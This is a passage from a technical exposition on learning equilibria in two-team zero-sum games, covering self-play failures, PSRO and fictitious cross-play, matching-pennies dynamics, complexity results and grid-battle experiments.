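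Let *s* = *p* + *q*. The team averages 1 − *s* against Paper and 3*pq* − *s* against Scissors. For a given *s*, the average against Scissors is highest when *p* = *q*, where it is 3*s*²/4 − *s*. This equals the average against Paper when *s* = 2/√3, or about 1.155, and both averages are then about −0.155. The team loses more to Paper if *s* is higher and more to Scissors if *s* is lower, unless *s* is so low that the team mostly plays Scissors and loses heavily to Rock. The team-maxmin value is therefore about −0.155, compared with a coordinated value of 0.

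| How the teammates choose | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1, after self-play | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A fair coin each | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Each chooses 0 with probability 0.577 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 | −0.155 |
| A shared secret signal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Because each team falls 0.155 short of its coordinated value, Schulman and Vazirani's argument implies that any equilibrium between players who mix separately has an exploitability of at least 0.31. The equilibrium that self-play finds has an exploitability of 2. Of the two causes of failure from the first section, being stuck therefore accounts for most of the exploitability, and the missing signal for only a small part.

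### Larger teams almost never escape

Xu and colleagues also analyse a game for two teams of *N* players, who again choose 0 or 1. If neither team is all 0s, the team with more 1s wins by the difference. A team of all 0s beats every other team. It gets *C*, which is much smaller than *N*, against a team of all 1s, and a tiny amount ε for each 1 chosen by any other team.

All zeros is the team equilibrium, and all ones is a local equilibrium. Take *N* = 10 and *C* = 1, and suppose both teams start with all ones. If players on one team switch to 0 one at a time, each of the first nine switches lowers that team's score by a point, so it is losing by 9 after nine switches. When the tenth player switches, the team wins by 1.

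A player who chooses 0 against ten ones therefore gains 10 if all nine teammates also choose 0, and loses 1 otherwise. The choice breaks even when the chance that all nine do so is 1/11. If each teammate tosses a fair coin, that chance is 1/512.

Xu and colleagues' theorem covers any learning rule with a property they call preference preservation. Such a rule never shifts probability from one action to another if the first has looked at least as good at every step so far. Many standard methods have this property, including fictitious self-play, multiplicative weights and counterfactual regret minimisation (the method behind many poker programs). Some of them provably reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

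By the theorem, self-play with such a rule can't reach all zeros if, at the start, the probability that all of a player's teammates choose 0 is at most 1/(*N* + 1 + 2*C* + ε) for every player. With *N* = 10 and *C* = 1, this threshold is about 1/13, and the nine teammates would each have to choose 0 about 75% of the time to exceed it. If every player's starting probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, self-play fails more than 98% of the time. This failure rate approaches 100% exponentially fast as teams grow, because the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N* while the chance that all the teammates choose 0 shrinks much faster.

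The theorem's condition guarantees failure, but self-play can also fail without it. Suppose all 20 players start with the same probability of choosing 0, and ε is 0.01. The payoffs imply that self-play then reaches all zeros only if that probability is above about 98.5%. As the opponents also choose more zeros, there are fewer ones to beat, so agreeing on zeros earns less.

### Seek, attack and defend

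The two games above have only two actions per player. Xu and colleagues' seek-attack-defend game has many more, and teammates must agree on how ambitious to be as well as on a plan.

Each player seeks, attacks or defends, and a player who seeks also picks a number from 0 to *A*. The seekers earn the sum of their numbers if those numbers differ by at most one. If the numbers are further apart, only seekers who picked 0 or 1 count, so the team earns almost nothing. If at least two opponents attack and nobody on the team defends, the team loses everything it earned. A team's payoff is its final reward minus the other team's.

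Xu and colleagues give a team equilibrium that mixes three plans: everyone seeks *A*, two players attack while the rest seek *A*, or one player defends while the rest seek *A*. The table shows the first team's payoff with four players per team, the size at which their odds balance.

| | Opponents all seek | Two opponents attack | One opponent defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seek | 0 | −2*A* | *A* |
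| Two attack | 2*A* | 0 | −*A* |
| One defends | −*A* | *A* | 0 |

This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. In the balanced mix, the team has everyone seek a quarter of the time, uses two attackers a quarter of the time, and uses one defender half the time. The team has to pick its plan at random as a group, because a single attacker achieves nothing.

When everyone on both sides seeks *A*, a player who attacks alone gives up *A* and takes nothing from the opponents. A player who defends alone also gives up *A* for nothing, because no one is attacking. So everyone seeking *A* is a local equilibrium, even though two teammates attacking together would gain 2*A*.

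None of the self-play methods that Xu and colleagues tried reached the team equilibrium. Besides plain and fictitious self-play, they tested follow-the-regularised-leader, replicator dynamics, multiplicative weights and counterfactual regret minimisation. These almost always ended with everyone seeking *A*. The players had learned to agree on the highest number, which is the hard part, but had not found a change of plan that involves two players. Xu and colleagues measured exploitability only against the three plans in the table, which is enough to detect this failure but could miss other weaknesses.

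### Training a whole team against a fixed opponent

One way to avoid the problem is to let a single policy control all the players on a team, which makes the game two-player. Xu and colleagues point out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, controlled all the units in its army this way. This isn't possible when players must act on their own information without communicating.

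Another way is to stop the opponents from changing while a team learns. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds up a collection of policies in rounds. For teams, each policy in the collection covers all the members, and the method runs as follows:

1. Start with one policy for the team, such as random play.
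2. Play the policies in the collection against one another and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose odds for drawing among the policies, for example the equilibrium odds of the small game it describes.
4. Train a new team from scratch against opponents who draw from the collection at those odds and don't learn.
5. Add the new team's policy to the collection and return to step 2. Stop when a new team can't do better than the policies already there.

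With equilibrium odds, team rock-paper-scissors takes only a few rounds. Starting from Rock, the first new team learns Paper. Paper beats Rock, so the equilibrium puts all the odds on Paper, and the next team learns Scissors. The odds are then a third each, and no new team can gain.

The collection also supplies the shared randomness, because the team can draw one policy from it before each game. If the two members drew separately from Rock, Paper and Scissors, they would often play parts of different plans. Against a team that always plays Scissors, they would lose an average of a third of a point per game, which is worse than they would do by tossing coins.

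Starting each new team from scratch gets it past Scissors. Against a team that always plays Scissors, a member gains by choosing 0 more often once the partner chooses 0 more than a third of the time. Two players who each start by choosing 0 half the time are already above that threshold. Suppose instead that each player's starting probability of choosing 0 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and both adjust in proportion to the gain from changing. They then reach Rock whenever the two starting probabilities add up to more than 2/3, which happens with probability 7/9.

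A new team that starts from an earlier policy loses this advantage. When Xu and colleagues ran PSRO without resets, it ended at Scissors, as self-play did. PSRO with resets and equal odds for every policy in the collection circled the ideal mix and approached it slowly. In the seek-attack-defend game, PSRO with equilibrium odds reached the team equilibrium, while versions without resets did about as badly as self-play.

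#### When a fresh start isn't enough

Xu and colleagues also prove that, in their *N*-player game, learning against a fixed opponent reaches all zeros from every starting point where self-play does, and from some others. For *N* = 10 and *C* = 1, players who share the same starting probability of choosing 0 need it to be about 77% against a fixed team of ones, compared with 98.5% in self-play.

That is a real improvement, but an untrained team of ten is far below 77%. A player does at least as well by choosing 0 as by choosing 1 only if the chance that all teammates choose 0 is at least 1/(*N* + *C*). For ten players this threshold is 1/11, but if everyone flips a fair coin the chance is only 1/512. Xu and colleagues' experiment on this game used three players per team and *C* = 1.5, so the chance with fair coins was 25%, just above the threshold of 22%. With a fourth player and the same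 *C*, the chance would be 12.5% and the threshold 18%, so players who start with fair coins and learn separately would go back to choosing 1.

So PSRO depends on a training method that can find the best joint reply. In *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, McAleer, Farina and colleagues prove that their method reaches a team equilibrium if each new team's reply is the best possible, and comes close if each reply is nearly the best. Finding the exact best reply is NP-hard in general, and in large games they approximate it with reinforcement learning.

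The same dependence affects the estimate of exploitability. PSRO estimates it from how much the newest team gained against the collection, which is useful in games too large for an exact calculation. But McAleer and colleagues note that this figure is only a lower bound. If the training method can't find Rock against Scissors, PSRO stops at Scissors and estimates its exploitability as zero.

Liu and colleagues raise a more specific objection to Team-PSRO, the method of McAleer and colleagues. Team-PSRO trains one neural network for all the teammates, which Liu and colleagues say limits the search to joint policies in which everyone behaves alike. In team rock-paper-scissors, this limit could make a team exploitable. If teammates must always choose the same action, they can play only Rock or Scissors, so the equilibrium is Rock, which a team that can play Paper beats every time.

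In practice the limit may be looser, because a shared network can give teammates different actions if its input differs between them, for instance by including each player's number. The football and poker games that McAleer and colleagues use also give players different views of the game. The objection is strongest when teammates receive identical inputs. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) covers teams whose members differ, where a single shared policy fits less well.

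Liu and colleagues' own version, S-PSRO, trains teammates one after another, so that each accounts for the changes earlier ones just made. In the seek-attack-defend game, it ended with lower exploitability than Team-PSRO and Online Double Oracle, another method that builds a collection of policies. Updating in sequence wouldn't free a team already at Scissors, because the first player to update could make no improvement. S-PSRO avoids this by starting each new team from scratch, as PSRO does.

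#### What the rounds cost

Each round of PSRO trains a new team from scratch, so in the seek-attack-defend game every new team has to relearn that its members should all seek the same number. Lanctot and colleagues had already noted that in complex games much of the basic behaviour may need relearning each time.

The number of rounds can also be large. Lanctot and colleagues point out that in the worst case the collection must include every strategy in the game, as it does in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses all three moves. A team's number of joint strategies grows exponentially with the number of members. In small card and dice games, however, McAleer and colleagues found that an exact version of the method got close to equilibrium long before the collection included every strategy.

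A method called mix-and-match gets more from each training round by combining one team member's part of one policy with another member's part of a different policy. In team rock-paper-scissors, a collection that holds Rock and Scissors would provide Paper without any training, since one player uses the Rock part and the other the Scissors part. In the small games tested, mix-and-match cut the number of training rounds but took longer overall because the table of results grew. In larger games, where training takes most of the time, it was faster.

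Which step takes the most computation depends on the game. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the games played to fill in the table took up most of the running time, and it replaces the growing collection with a small window of policies. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) makes training more efficient by letting players learn from the same recorded games. In complex games this alone gave biased results, because the recordings lacked situations that a new policy would reach, but adding some exploration restored the accuracy. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses regret minimisation, a family of learning rules, to set the final odds for drawing each policy, and had the lowest exploitability of the variants it compared. None of these changes makes it easier for separate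 teammates to discover a joint move.

### Fictitious cross-play

Xu and colleagues designed fictitious cross-play (FXP) to keep the speed of self-play while using fresh teams to expose its mistakes. FXP trains two policies for the team at the same time, a main policy that should end up strong and a counter policy meant to beat it.

1. Start both policies at random, and keep a collection of past versions of each.
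2. Train the main policy against itself in a fixed share of games, usually 20%. In the rest, it plays past main and counter policies.
3. Train the counter policy only against past main policies, which don't change. Start it from scratch in each round, or from an early, half-trained version.
4. Add both policies to their collections, update the odds for drawing opponents and return to step 2. The main policy continues from where it was.

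In team rock-paper-scissors, the main policy drifts to Scissors, as it would in self-play, where both members would have to change their actions to improve the result. A fresh counter team then trains against Scissors and learns Rock. Against Rock, one member of the main team can improve the result alone by switching to 0, because the team then plays Paper and wins.

Suppose the main policy plays Scissors and meets a counter team playing Rock in a share *h* of its games and Scissors in the rest. One member's switch gains 2 against Rock and loses 1 against Scissors. The average change is 3*h* − 1, so the switch raises the average payoff only if the main policy meets Rock more than a third of the time. For large games, Xu and colleagues draw the main policy's opponents in proportion to how often they beat it, so a successful counter team appears more often.

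In the team rock-paper-scissors runs, FXP reached the ideal mix quickly, while PSRO with equal odds was still circling it. Both had the same total number of steps, including those FXP spent on counter policies. In the three-player version of the *N*-player game, FXP reached the team equilibrium in 85 steps, PSRO with equilibrium odds in 102, and Online Double Oracle in 561. The self-play methods and PSRO with equal odds had not reached it after 1,000 steps.

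The saving over PSRO in that game is small. In the seek-attack-defend game it was larger, since the main policy keeps the skill of seeking together while a PSRO team has to relearn it. When Xu and colleagues restarted FXP's training from scratch in every round, the method needed 943 steps there instead of 523. (One caption in the paper states the comparison the other way round, but the text and the step counts agree.)

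A higher share of self-play games can speed up training, but too high a share leads it to the local equilibrium. In the seek-attack-defend game, FXP settled quickly at the local equilibrium when the share was 80% or 100%. It reached the team equilibrium with shares from 0 to 60%, and 60% was fastest. A designer who doesn't already know the team equilibrium can't easily tell which equilibrium training has reached, because the main policy's games against itself look balanced at both. That is a reason to choose a lower share than the fastest one, as Xu and colleagues did with their usual 20%.

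FXP also needs more computation per round than self-play because it trains a second team solely to beat the first. It shares PSRO's weakness: if a fresh counter team can't find the joint move that beats the main policy, the main policy never trains against that move. Xu and colleagues' theorems cover self-play and learning against a fixed opponent, but don't prove that FXP reaches a team equilibrium. Their evidence for FXP is experimental, including the grid battles and simulated football covered later. *Learning Global Nash Equilibrium in Team Competitive Games with Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method and again reports the lowest exploitability in matrix games and grid battles.

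All these methods assume that someone trains the whole team before it plays. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* proposes a rule for agents who learn separately. Each agent responds to its teammates' most recent actions and its running estimate of what the other teams do, and it sometimes keeps its old action instead of updating. This stops teammates from all switching at once and failing to coordinate. It wouldn't by itself get a team away from Scissors, because the best reply to a partner who has just chosen 1 is still to choose 1. At least one member would have to keep playing a move that looks worse until the partner follows.

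## Four players learning matching pennies: why play does not settle

In team rock-paper-scissors, self-play gets stuck at a bad equilibrium, but in a game closely related to two-team matching pennies, standard learning methods never settle. Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis introduced this related game in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*. It was inspired by the game that Schulman and Vazirani used to measure how much a team loses by committing first.

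Two pairs, A and B, play that game, except that a pair that agrees wins *w* instead of 1 from a divided pair, where *w* is between 0 and 1. The table gives A's payoff.

| | B: both heads | B: divided | B: both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both heads | 1 | *w* | −1 |
| A: divided | −*w* | 0 | −*w* |
| A: both tails | −1 | *w* | 1 |

With the original penalty of 1, play can get stuck. If A plays heads and B plays tails, A loses 1, and a member of A who switches alone still loses 1. With a smaller penalty *w*, the first switch cuts the loss to *w*, and the partner's switch then turns it into a win of 1. B is then losing, and its members have the same reason to switch one after the other. Eight switches bring all four players back to their starting choices, and each switch benefits the player who makes it.

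### An equilibrium with nothing holding it in place

Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which all four players toss fair coins. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the probabilities of heads for A's members, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ those for B's. If *P* is the chance that A's members agree with each other and *Q* the chance that B's do, A's average payoff works out as

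(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ − 1) + *w*(*P* − *Q*).

The first part is ordinary matching pennies, and the second is the penalty for disagreeing.

When all four players use fair coins, both parts are zero. If one member of A changes their odds, the first part stays at zero because *y*₁ + *y*₂ is still 1. The second part also stays at zero, because the partner's fair coin matches any choice half the time. So nobody gains by deviating alone. If both members of A switch to always playing heads, they always agree, *P* rises from 1/2 to 1, and A gains *w*/2. B could gain as much in the same way, so the team exploitability of this equilibrium is *w*.

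Players who randomise separately can't do better than that. A pair that commits first can guarantee itself only −*w*/2, but with a secret shared coin it could guarantee 0. The duality gap is therefore *w*, and exploitability can't fall below *w*. In team rock-paper-scissors most of the exploitability came from players being stuck, but here all of it comes from the lack of a secret shared coin.

Learners can drift away from fair coins because a player who changes strategy while everyone else tosses fair coins neither gains nor loses. Suppose B's members toss fair coins and one member of A plays heads with probability *x*. The other member then gains *w*(2*x* − 1) by playing heads instead of tails. This gain is zero at *x* = 1/2. At *x* = 0.51, with *w* = 1/2, it is 0.01, which is small but enough to make a learner favour heads. The first member then has a reason to play heads even more often,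 and so on.

Once A leans towards heads, each member of B gains by leaning towards tails, and B's partners reinforce each other just as A's did. B's lean grows until it outweighs the pull between A's partners, and A turns towards tails too. The next table shows four players with *w* = 1/2 who repeatedly shift their probability of heads by 0.01 times how much more heads would earn them than tails. Partners start with the same probability, so their probabilities stay equal.

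| Step | Heads probability, each member of A | Heads probability, each member of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 159 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 238 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 317 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 388 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

The pairs chase each other in a widening spiral until B's members always play tails. They keep playing tails until A's probability of heads falls below a quarter, then start moving back towards heads. Play at the edges is also much easier to exploit. The exploitability is 2 when each pair always plays one side, compared with 1/2 when all four players flip fair coins.

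Play does not settle because, near the equilibrium, a lean that partners share grows at rate 2*w* as it rotates between the pairs. One full turn multiplies it by about e^(2π*w*), or 23 when *w* = 1/2. Any difference between partners shrinks at the same rate.

A player's payoff is linear in their own probability, so it doesn't pull them back towards a mixture. As a result, the growth rates of disturbances add up to zero, and if some disturbances die out, others must grow.

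Kalogiannis and colleagues use this to prove a more general result about gradient descent-ascent, the method in the table, in which every player keeps adjusting their strategy in the direction that improves their own payoff. The result concerns equilibria in which every player mixes over all their actions. If forcing one player to use a single action would leave some teammate no longer indifferent between their own actions, learners with small steps will almost never reach that equilibrium. In matching pennies, a player whose partner always plays heads strictly prefers heads, so the learners will almost never reach the equilibrium in which everyone flips a fair coin. They note that the same is generally true of mixed equilibria, except in games with coincidental ties between payoffs.

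### Four standard methods that fail

Even between two single players, gradient descent-ascent drifts slowly away from equilibrium in ordinary matching pennies because its steps overshoot. Researchers have designed corrections for this. The optimistic version adjusts each step by the latest change in the gradient. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses it to take the real step from the original point. Optimistic multiplicative weights makes a similar correction to the optimistic version's, but multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them.

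Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that all four methods fail in generalised matching pennies. If the players start at random, the probability that their play settles anywhere is zero. Some starting points do lead to the equilibrium, but they make up no more of the possible starting points than a line does of a square's area. For example, if A's members start at 0.6 and 0.4 and B's at exactly 0.5, gradient descent-ascent reaches the fair-coin equilibrium because A's members lean equally in opposite directions, but any slight rounding error would prevent this.

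The corrections don't help because they only fix overshooting. In ordinary matching pennies, infinitely small steps would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, so fixing the overshoot is enough. Here the partners push each other away from the equilibrium however small the steps are.

The theorem holds only for step sizes below 1/4 for gradient descent-ascent and below *w*/2 for the extra-gradient method, so the second limit shrinks with the penalty. With *w* = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, twenty times the limit, the extra-gradient correction is stronger than the partners' push. A calculation of the update near the equilibrium shows that each step then shrinks the shared lean by about 1.7%, so play that starts nearby does settle. No step size has this effect when *w* = 1/2. The failure to settle is therefore more robust when the penalty for disagreement is large.

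In a zero-sum game between two single players, many learning rules keep play moving, but its average over time approaches an equilibrium. This guarantee does not hold for teams. Kalogiannis and colleagues changed the payoffs so that heads and tails were no longer symmetric, for instance by doubling the stakes when A's members both play heads against an agreed pair. In their experiments, the averages of all four methods then settled at points that were not Nash equilibria.

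### Pulling play back towards a moving estimate

The same researchers propose a fix borrowed from control engineering. Each player keeps a second number, an estimate of where the equilibrium is, and adds a pull towards it to every gradient step. The estimate drifts slowly towards the player's current probability. No player has to know the equilibrium or exchange anything with a partner.

The strength of the pull must be above 2*w*, so that it exceeds the push between partners, and below 2*w* + 2/*w*. For *w* = 1/2 the range is 1 to 5, and a strength of 1.1 brought play to the fair coins in the researchers' experiment.

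The method depends on the spiral it is meant to remove, because the slow estimate stays near the centre by averaging over play as it circles. If play drifted away in a straight line, the estimate would follow it and no strength would work. In general, every growing disturbance must rotate fast enough relative to its growth. Kalogiannis and colleagues also prove that some form of feedback can stabilise almost any equilibrium, but they concede that finding the right one may require knowing the equilibrium in advance, and that players might have to react to one another's estimates.

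Even where the conditions hold, play settles only if the players start close enough to the equilibrium. Settling there also doesn't protect them from a pair that agrees to move together.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A separate question is whether any method could find equilibria in team games quickly. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and computer scientists classify problems that always have a solution by the reason one must exist.

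Some problems always have a solution because a search that keeps improving a score must eventually stop, though it may take an astronomical number of steps. These problems form the class PLS. Others always have a solution because they amount to following a path through a huge network in which every path has two ends. Someone who starts at one end knows that another exists, but nothing along the way indicates how far off it is. These problems form the class PPAD, which includes finding Nash equilibria in games of any kind. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a third class, CLS, as the problems for which both reasons apply. A problem is complete for a class if it is as hard as anything in it, and nobody knows a fast method for the complete problems of any of the three classes.

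#### One opponent

When a team faces one opponent, there is a score, namely what the team's current strategies guarantee. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, turned this into a method:

1. The opponent picks the best reply to the team's current strategies.
2. Each team member moves a small step in the direction that reduces the damage.
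3. A linear program looks for a mixed strategy for the opponent that would leave no team member wanting to change.
4. If the result is close enough to an equilibrium, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

This is fast for moderate precision (see the section on three-player matching pennies). But the time grows with 1/ε, where ε is the largest gain from deviating that the user will tolerate, so each extra decimal digit multiplies the bound on the time. There is probably no method that can add digits with little extra time, because the problem is CLS-complete at that level of precision.

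#### Two against two

Step 3 fails when the opponent is a team. The linear program may produce a mixture of joint choices, such as both heads half the time and both tails half the time, which players choosing separately can't carry out. For several years it was unclear whether another approach would work.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni, in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the general problem behind gradient descent-ascent is PPAD-hard. In that problem, one side adjusts its variables to lower a function while the other adjusts its own to raise it, and the goal is a point where neither can improve by a small step. They note that, unlike ordinary minimisation, the problem has no single score that keeps improving, which fits the common observation that such methods cycle. The eight switches in matching pennies are a small example, because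 they form a loop and no score can rise at every step of a loop.

In June 2026, two groups extended the result to teams. Anagnostides and colleagues proved, as mentioned in the first section, that two-against-two games are PPAD-complete and so as hard as games in general. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, independently proved them PPAD-hard. Earlier proofs had shown only CLS-hardness at extreme precision, which, as Bernasconi and colleagues point out, did not exclude a method whose running time grows polynomially with 1/ε, like the one for a single opponent. The new proofs rule out such a method unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

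| Sides | Finding a Nash equilibrium when members mix separately |
|---|---|
| One player against one | Fast, by linear programming |
| A team against one opponent | Fast for moderate precision, CLS-complete for very high precision |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete even for moderate precision |

#### What hardness means for a particular game

These results are about the hardest games of each kind as the games get larger. They don't make generalised matching pennies hard, since symmetry suggests its equilibrium and a page of algebra confirms it. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) notes that the hard examples in the June proofs need a number of variables that grows with the size of the problem.

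Anagnostides and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation of why natural learning methods fail in two-against-two games. The explanation holds for the class as a whole, because a simple rule that always reached an equilibrium quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in PPAD quickly. It explains little about why these methods fail in a particular small game. Gradient methods fail in matching pennies because of the push between partners, which would exist even if PPAD problems turned out to be easy.

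The theorem leaves open whether finding a rough equilibrium, with a fixed tolerance that doesn't shrink as the game grows, is hard for two small teams, and nobody knows the answer. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves that learners that see only payoffs and slopes sometimes need exponentially many measurements. Unlike the theorem, this result doesn't rely on an unproven assumption about PPAD, but it is about general functions, which can be far more irregular than the payoffs of a finite team game.

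If partners can share a secret signal, each pair acts as a single player, and small games are no longer hard to solve. With ten actions per player, the linear program uses a 100-by-100 table, which a computer can handle easily. The table becomes too big for large teams because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size.

#### Opponents who don't depend on one another

Two-against-two games are hard because each opponent's payoff can depend on what the other opponent does. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) studies a team that faces several opponents, such as rangers facing poachers, where each opponent's payoff depends only on the team's actions and their own. These opponents gain nothing by coordinating. If step 3 produces a joint mixture for them, each can play their own part of it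 separately without changing any payoff. The method for one opponent therefore still works, and the number of rounds it needs doesn't become unmanageable as opponents are added.

In the example, two agents guard two locations against two intruders. At the equilibrium, each agent guards the first location four times in five, and the team loses 0.64 on average. Every other joint choice would also lose 0.64, so the agents have nothing to gain from coordinating. The game is therefore a fair test of the computation, but it can't show a coordination failure.

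Hollender and colleagues found a similar dividing line for games in which payoffs are sums over pairs of players. The problem is CLS-complete when the opponents are independent. They left open whether it is harder when the opponents depend on each other, and the June 2026 proofs showed that it is. Matching pennies with a penalty is a game of this kind, and the penalty makes B's members depend on each other.

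### Learning to act as one player

*Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games*, by Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, aims at a different target. The learners don't look for a Nash equilibrium between separate players. They try to make each team's average joint play approach a team equilibrium, without any communication. In full, the rule that the last section sketched is:

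1. Every player keeps a running average of the joint actions of each opposing team.
2. In each round, chance picks one member of each team to reconsider. The others repeat their last action.
3. The chosen member works out what each of their actions would earn against those averages if their teammates repeated their last moves. They then pick at random, with a strong preference for better actions. A "temperature" sets how often they pick a worse one.

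Random errors let a rock-paper-scissors team leave Scissors, which it would never do if its members always played best replies. At a temperature of 0.1, used in most of the paper's simulations, a member who reconsiders makes the losing switch away from Scissors about once in 22,000 times. Half the time, the partner reconsiders next and completes the move to Rock, after which neither has a reason to go back. The escape takes around 44,000 rounds if the opponents stay at Scissors.

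A higher temperature speeds up the escape, which takes only about 300 rounds at 0.2, but makes the final play less precise. The theorem bounds the team exploitability of the long-run averages by the temperature times the natural logarithm of the number of joint actions. For four players with two actions each, the bound is 0.28 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.55 at 0.2.

The central step of the proof is that if the opponents' averages stayed fixed, a team would in the long run play each joint action as often as a single player choosing among joint actions with the same random errors. The averages actually change, but more and more slowly, so the team has time to adjust. Two teams that follow the rule therefore behave approximately like two single players, for whom a similar averaging rule is known to work.

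In matching pennies with *w* = 1/2 and a temperature of 0.1, the averages that sustain themselves under this rule are ones where each pair agrees in about 99% of rounds, half on heads and half on tails. Their exploitability is below 0.01, compared with 0.5 when all four players flip fair coins independently. This does not contradict the hardness results, which concern partners who mix separately, because the partners' average play here is correlated.

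Donmez and colleagues tested the rule on two teams of four. It came close to a team equilibrium, while multiplicative weights and a smoothed version of ordinary fictitious play did not. Learning was faster when each team acted as two coordinated pairs, and fastest when each team coordinated fully. They give no guarantee about speed, and some of their runs lasted a million rounds.

The guarantee also covers only averages. It applies when the other teams follow the same rule or keep to a fixed strategy, but an opponent who watches the latest round can still exploit the team. Suppose A's members have just both played heads. Only one of them can change, so next round they will either both play heads again or be divided. If B's members both play tails, they win 1 in the first case and *w* in the second. Each pair's members agree in nearly every round, so B can do this almost all the time. To be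 safe against such an opponent, a pair would have to stop learning and use a secret shared signal to draw a joint choice each round from the averages it has found.

### Which equilibrium should a team aim for?

Kalogiannis and colleagues defend the Nash equilibrium, in which players mix separately, even though a shared signal makes teams safer and small games easier to solve. They accept that agreeing beforehand is better for a team, but argue that it is often impossible. The players may have no common source of randomness, or only one that is unreliable or visible to the opposing team. They may not know in advance who is on their side. In some games, the players on a side aren't a team by design. For example, many customers may each try to use as much of a telecom network as possible while the providers try to keep delays down.

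They also argue that learning programs often don't know the game before they play it. Such programs could agree beforehand on a rule for learning, but not on a plan for the game.

These are good reasons to expect separate mixing in some settings, but a team can rely on them more for its own side than for its opponents. It knows whether its own members can share a signal, but it rarely knows this about its opponents, who may learn to coordinate even if they can't today. Donmez and colleagues study airport security, where three intruders decide separately which of six gates to attack. They argue that the defender should treat uncoordinated attackers as a single decision-maker, because the attackers can learn to get round the defences as if they had a common plan.

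The cautious approach is therefore to assume that one's own side has only the coordination it is sure of and that the other side can coordinate fully. This gives the team-maxmin value. In generalised matching pennies, the team-maxmin strategy is to flip fair coins, as in the Nash equilibrium, so a pair without a signal should play the same way under either concept. Each pair averages 0 in the Nash equilibrium, but fair coins guarantee only −*w*/2 against opponents who can move together.

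## Trained teams in grid battles and simulated football

In a game with a handful of actions, researchers can measure exactly how exploitable a strategy is by computing a team's best joint reply to it. In larger games the players are neural networks, and nobody can compute that reply. Researchers instead train a new team against one that has finished training and measure how much the new team gains. Any weakness it finds is real, but it may miss others, so the result is a lower bound on team exploitability. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used small networks.

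### A battle that nobody starts

Xu and colleagues trained teams of three to fight in MAgent Battle, a game on a 15-by-15 grid. At each step a player moves to a nearby square or attacks one of the eight squares around it. Players have at most 10 health points, lose 2 when hit and recover 0.1 per step. A team gains 0.1 points for a hit and 10 for a kill, and the other team loses the same amount. The game ends when one team is dead, or after 200 steps.

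These rules favour attacking together. Three players who hit the same opponent kill it in two steps, while a single attacker needs six. A player who approaches three opponents alone will probably die before doing much damage.

Teams of three trained by self-play stood at the edge of the map and attacked towards their opponents without ever approaching them. All three could win by advancing together, but a player who advanced alone would do worse, as with Scissors in team rock-paper-scissors. Xu and colleagues call this a local equilibrium, which they infer from the teams' behaviour because the game is too large for an exact check.

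Players with separate rewards can fall into the same trap. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) studied a game in which three players share a prize of 1. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. If one differs, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Two learners faced a third player who never changed action. Both learners could have got 1/2 by choosing the other action, but a learner who switched alone would get nothing. Unless they started at the better solution, they ended up matching the third player, for 1/3 each.

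#### How exploitable the teams were

Xu and colleagues compared seven training methods in MAgent Battle. Each method trained for 100 million steps, and they averaged the results over three random seeds. To estimate exploitability, they trained new opponents against each finished team for another 20 million steps. They also gave each team an Elo rating based on its results against the other teams. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games.

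| Training method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.66 | 782 |
| Neural replicator dynamics | 26.72 | 1143 |
| PSRO, equal odds | 24.63 | 1495 |
| PSRO, equilibrium odds | 22.54 | 1544 |
| Online Double Oracle | 21.76 | 1589 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.21 | 1627 |
| Fictitious cross-play | 10.62 | 1832 |

Xu and colleagues define exploitability as the sum of the gains against both sides, which here are copies of the same team. An exploitability of 28.66 therefore means that the new opponents beat the self-play team by about 14 points per game, or more than one net kill. They beat the team from fictitious cross-play, a method that trains a team against new opponents designed to beat it, by about 5 points. That team was much less exploitable, but still some way from a team equilibrium.

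The cross-play team learned to wait for opponents to come forward and then attack them together. When opponents stayed back, the team sometimes advanced as a group and sometimes waited until the game ended in a tie.

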